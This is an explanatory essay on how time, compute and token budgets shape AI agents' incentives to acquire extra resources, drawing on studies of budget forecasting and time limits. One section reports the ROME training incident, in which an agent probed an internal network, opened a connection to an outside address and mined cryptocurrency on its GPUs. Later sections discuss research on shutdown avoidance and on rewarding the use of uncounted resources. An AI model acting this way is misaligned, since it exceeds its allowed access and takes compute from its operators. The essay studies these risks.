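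When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent ran out of money instead, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours remaining. An outer program restarted it whenever it stopped while it still had some of each budget left. Most of the money went on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The account of this run mentions no attempt to get more tokens, but an agent can't make one after its last token is gone.

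Restarting an agent that quits early can make its budget bind without any change to the model. According to the public leaderboard for *PostTrainBench*, where many agents quit early, someone prompted the GPT-5.5 agent to continue each time it stopped before the deadline. An operator who wants to use the whole budget has good reason to do this. But it also overrides these agents' readiness to give up, which was the main thing keeping them from seeking more resources.

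Some agents stop early across many runs. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 open-ended tasks, such as speeding up a program or training a better model, with time limits of two to twelve hours. Agents on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for an average of only 70 and 66 minutes per task. They scored about 0.66 and 0.65 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they still had room to improve. Gemini produced only two or three evaluated versions per run, and the first already reached 84% of its eventual best score. Limits of five hours, ten hours or ten machine-hours would probably all have had the same effect on such an agent.

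### Forecasting what a task will cost

To get help in time, an agent has to predict that its budget will run short. Lin, Wang and colleagues tested whether agents can do this in *BAGEN*. They recorded complete runs without enforcing a budget, then replayed each run to the same model one turn at a time and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible within the budget.

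In the paper's example, an agent has 1,400 tokens to find out where the author of *The Hobbit* studied. The first search identifies J. R. R. Tolkien and uses 420 tokens. The agent predicts that it needs another 450 to 700, and it needs 570, so the forecast counts as correct. Asking for forecasts on recorded runs keeps the tokens used for forecasting separate from those used for the task, but it also means that the forecasts couldn't affect what the agent did.

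The experiments covered five models and four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, programming problems and a simulated warehouse. In every setting, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On programming problems that the agents went on to solve, Claude Opus 4.7's estimated range contained the true cost 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best there, at 44%. Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at judging whether they could finish them, with a correlation of about 0.35.

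The models also predicted failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run.

Late recognition should weaken the incentive to get another machine much more under a time limit than under a compute cap. Take the ten-hour job in which 90% of the work can run in parallel. A second machine adds 8.2 units of work if it starts at once, but only 1.6 if the agent sees the need for it after eight hours. Under a compute cap with no deadline, an uncounted machine is still useful however late the agent thinks of it. (The forecasts were mostly about tokens, so agents might judge hours better or worse.)

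Some of this awareness is easy to train. On the box-pushing puzzle, a small model judged feasibility correctly 25.5% of the time before training and about 90% afterward. Predicting resource use was harder, and the model's ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% afterward. The same kind of training reached 57% on the search task and 79% on warehouse costs. But models kept only 17% to 36% of their trained reward on a different task, so an agent trained to budget one kind of job may be poor at budgeting another.

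Stopping each run as soon as the model called it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. Lin and colleagues estimate that this would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent could use the same forecast to ask for more tokens or look for another source of them. Better forecasting therefore makes an agent easier to stop early, but also better able to act on an incentive to acquire more.

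### Keeping track of time

Agents don't handle time limits much better. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how long models normally took on math and science questions, then set limits at 0.75, 1, 2 and 3 times that duration. The models had a tool that reported the elapsed time and were instructed to treat time as their most critical resource.

With three-quarters of its usual time, GPT-5.1 finished 33% of a set of competition math problems before the limit, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better. GPT-5.1 checked the timer on 40% of those problems and on 8% of the questions in the other two sets, while DeepSeek-V3.2 checked it every time. Checking the timer was therefore not enough to make a model finish before the limit. The research agents also checked their budgets often and still used them badly.

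The smaller Qwen3 models also changed little when they had more time, giving only slightly longer answers with three times the usual duration than with three-quarters of it. These models are all old, but the results fit later evidence from research agents that a longer limit doesn't by itself make an agent try harder.

Ma and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter model to use its time. An answer after the deadline earned nothing, and a wrong answer on time earned a small fixed reward. A correct answer on time earned that reward, a point for being correct and a bonus proportional to

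sin(πt / 2T)

where t is the time taken and T is the limit. Finishing at half time earned 71% of the bonus, and finishing just before the deadline earned nearly all of it. After this training, the model finished 53% of the competition problems on time, up from 30%, and it wrote longer answers when it had more time.

Besides the initial examples, the reward also seems to have affected whether the model finished on time. After training on examples of well-timed work, the model finished 47% of the competition problems on time. Further training that rewarded only correct answers lowered this to 33%, while further training with the time bonus raised it to 53%. Ordinary training for success may therefore make agents worse at keeping to a time limit.

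The bonus trains an agent to use nearly all its time instead of stopping early. The time limit will then constrain the agent more often, so it will have more use for outside help. But the bonus doesn't directly reward getting another machine, because it depends only on elapsed time. An agent that used a second machine to finish early would lose some of the bonus. The extra machine would benefit an agent only if it made a correct answer more likely.

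### Limits that do bind

Time limits still stop many agents. Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 command-line tasks, such as compiling an old program or recovering a password, each with its own time limit and a test for success. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts ended because time ran out. The share was 68% with Claude Code and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI.

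Many of these attempts would have succeeded with more time. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4's success rate was about 20 percentage points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than with a simpler one called Terminus-2. With up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it shrank from 30 points to 5. The simpler scaffold had mainly slowed the agents down rather than making them less able to solve the tasks.

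Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the agents that quit after an hour. A Terminal-Bench task has an endpoint, and an agent that hasn't reached it can often detect that something is still broken. On an open-ended task, the agent has to decide when the result is good enough, and many agents stop too soon. A time limit may therefore create a stronger incentive to acquire more resources on a task with a distant endpoint than on a task with none, which is the reverse of what one would expect from an agent that always tries to raise its score. The comparison is rough, because the tasks and limits differ in other ways too.

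A timeout shows that an agent was still working when it had to stop, but not that it had planned for the deadline or would have taken another machine to meet it. For many of these tasks, a faster model might have helped more than a second machine. Ma and colleagues saw the benefit of speed in the text adventure *Detective*. When the game responded instantly and models had 50 to 120 seconds, an eight-billion-parameter model beat versions with 14 and 32 billion because it could take more turns. When each action took about 50 seconds, the largest model did best. A time limit can therefore make access to a faster model valuable even if the work can't run in parallel.

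### Cryptocurrency mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports a striking case of an agent misusing computing resources, though the misuse has no known connection to a budget. A team at Alibaba was training ROME, a model for programming and other tasks that involve tools. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

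The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. In one case, it opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone control the machine remotely. It also mined cryptocurrency on some of the GPUs the team had provided.

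Nobody had asked the agent to do this, and its tasks didn't require it. The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools by trial and error. That may be right, since money is useful for many goals, but the evidence doesn't settle it. The firewall records and logs connect the traffic to the agent's actions, but they don't show what the agent would have done with the money. The agent could also have been repeating something from its training data, or running a program whose effects it didn't understand.

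The mining reduced the computation available for training, so it's a poor example of an agent gathering machines to do its task better. The description of the incident mentions no time limit, compute cap or token cap that would explain it. If a budget did apply, its effect would have depended on whether the agent needed the GPUs for its own task. Each hour of mining would have taken an hour away from useful work only if a compute cap counted the mining and was binding. A time limit would only have ended the mining sooner.

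A log of what each agent ran on the GPUs might have revealed the mining even if no limit deterred it. In this case, the firewall detected it by monitoring network traffic rather than counting hours. In response, the team built training tasks that contained security risks, along with examples of agents handling them safely.

### How often agents seek resources

A single incident is weak evidence of how often agents do such things. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests whether agents break rules when a shortcut would serve their task, in realistic settings that do little to encourage rule-breaking. It distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to choose. ROME could open an outside connection and mine cryptocurrency, but the report on it gives no rate for predicting how often another agent would do the same.

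According to *Instrumental Choices*, the closest earlier work is by Hopman and colleagues, who looked for resource acquisition, attempts to avoid shutdown and attempts to protect a goal from change. Agents rarely did any of these in realistic scenarios, but adding a few lines to the prompt that encouraged them to act more independently could change the rates greatly. Ramp Labs also found that rewording the choice changed how often an agent extended its budget. If wording matters this much, researchers who compare a time limit with a compute cap need to describe both in nearly the same words, or they may measure the effect of the wording rather than that of the budget type.

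### Will training make budgets matter more?

This evidence could mean that the kind of budget hardly matters. An agent that never looks at its counter acts the same whether the counter shows hours, machine-hours or tokens. An agent that stops after an hour has no use for a second machine under any of these budgets. And the ROME case suggests that agents can misuse computing resources for reasons unrelated to how much work they can finish. If so, an operator should worry about passwords, network access and monitoring, and choose the budget for convenience.

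The other reading is that today's agents ignore budgets mainly because few developers have trained them not to. Ramp Labs suggests this explanation for its own results, saying that nothing in training rewards a model for being frugal or ties a decision to its price. The training experiments support this reading. The model that Ma and colleagues trained began to adjust its work to the time available, and the agents that Lamb and colleagues trained with a step limit put more calls into each step. Both experiments used small models that had mostly ignored these limits before training.

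The second reading fits the evidence better. However, the models had no access to a machine or an account outside the budget in either experiment, so it is unclear whether a trained agent would look for resources elsewhere.

What an agent learns probably depends on the options it has during training. If the only way to succeed within a token cap is to write shorter programs, training rewards shorter programs. If the agent can also call a model whose tokens don't count toward the cap, and doing so raises its score, training rewards that too, much as it rewarded programs that moved their work to a stream the timer didn't measure. A developer could prevent this by counting that model's tokens during training or by giving no reward for runs that use it.

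Developers also have commercial reasons to train agents that use their budgets well. Customers don't want an agent that gives up after one of the ten hours they paid for, or one that reaches its token cap before submitting its work. Training that fixes both problems would produce agents that notice when a budget constrains them, forecast what they need and keep working until the limit. Those agents would be much closer to the idealized agent in the theory, so the choice of budget could affect them greatly even if it made little difference to GPT-5.4.
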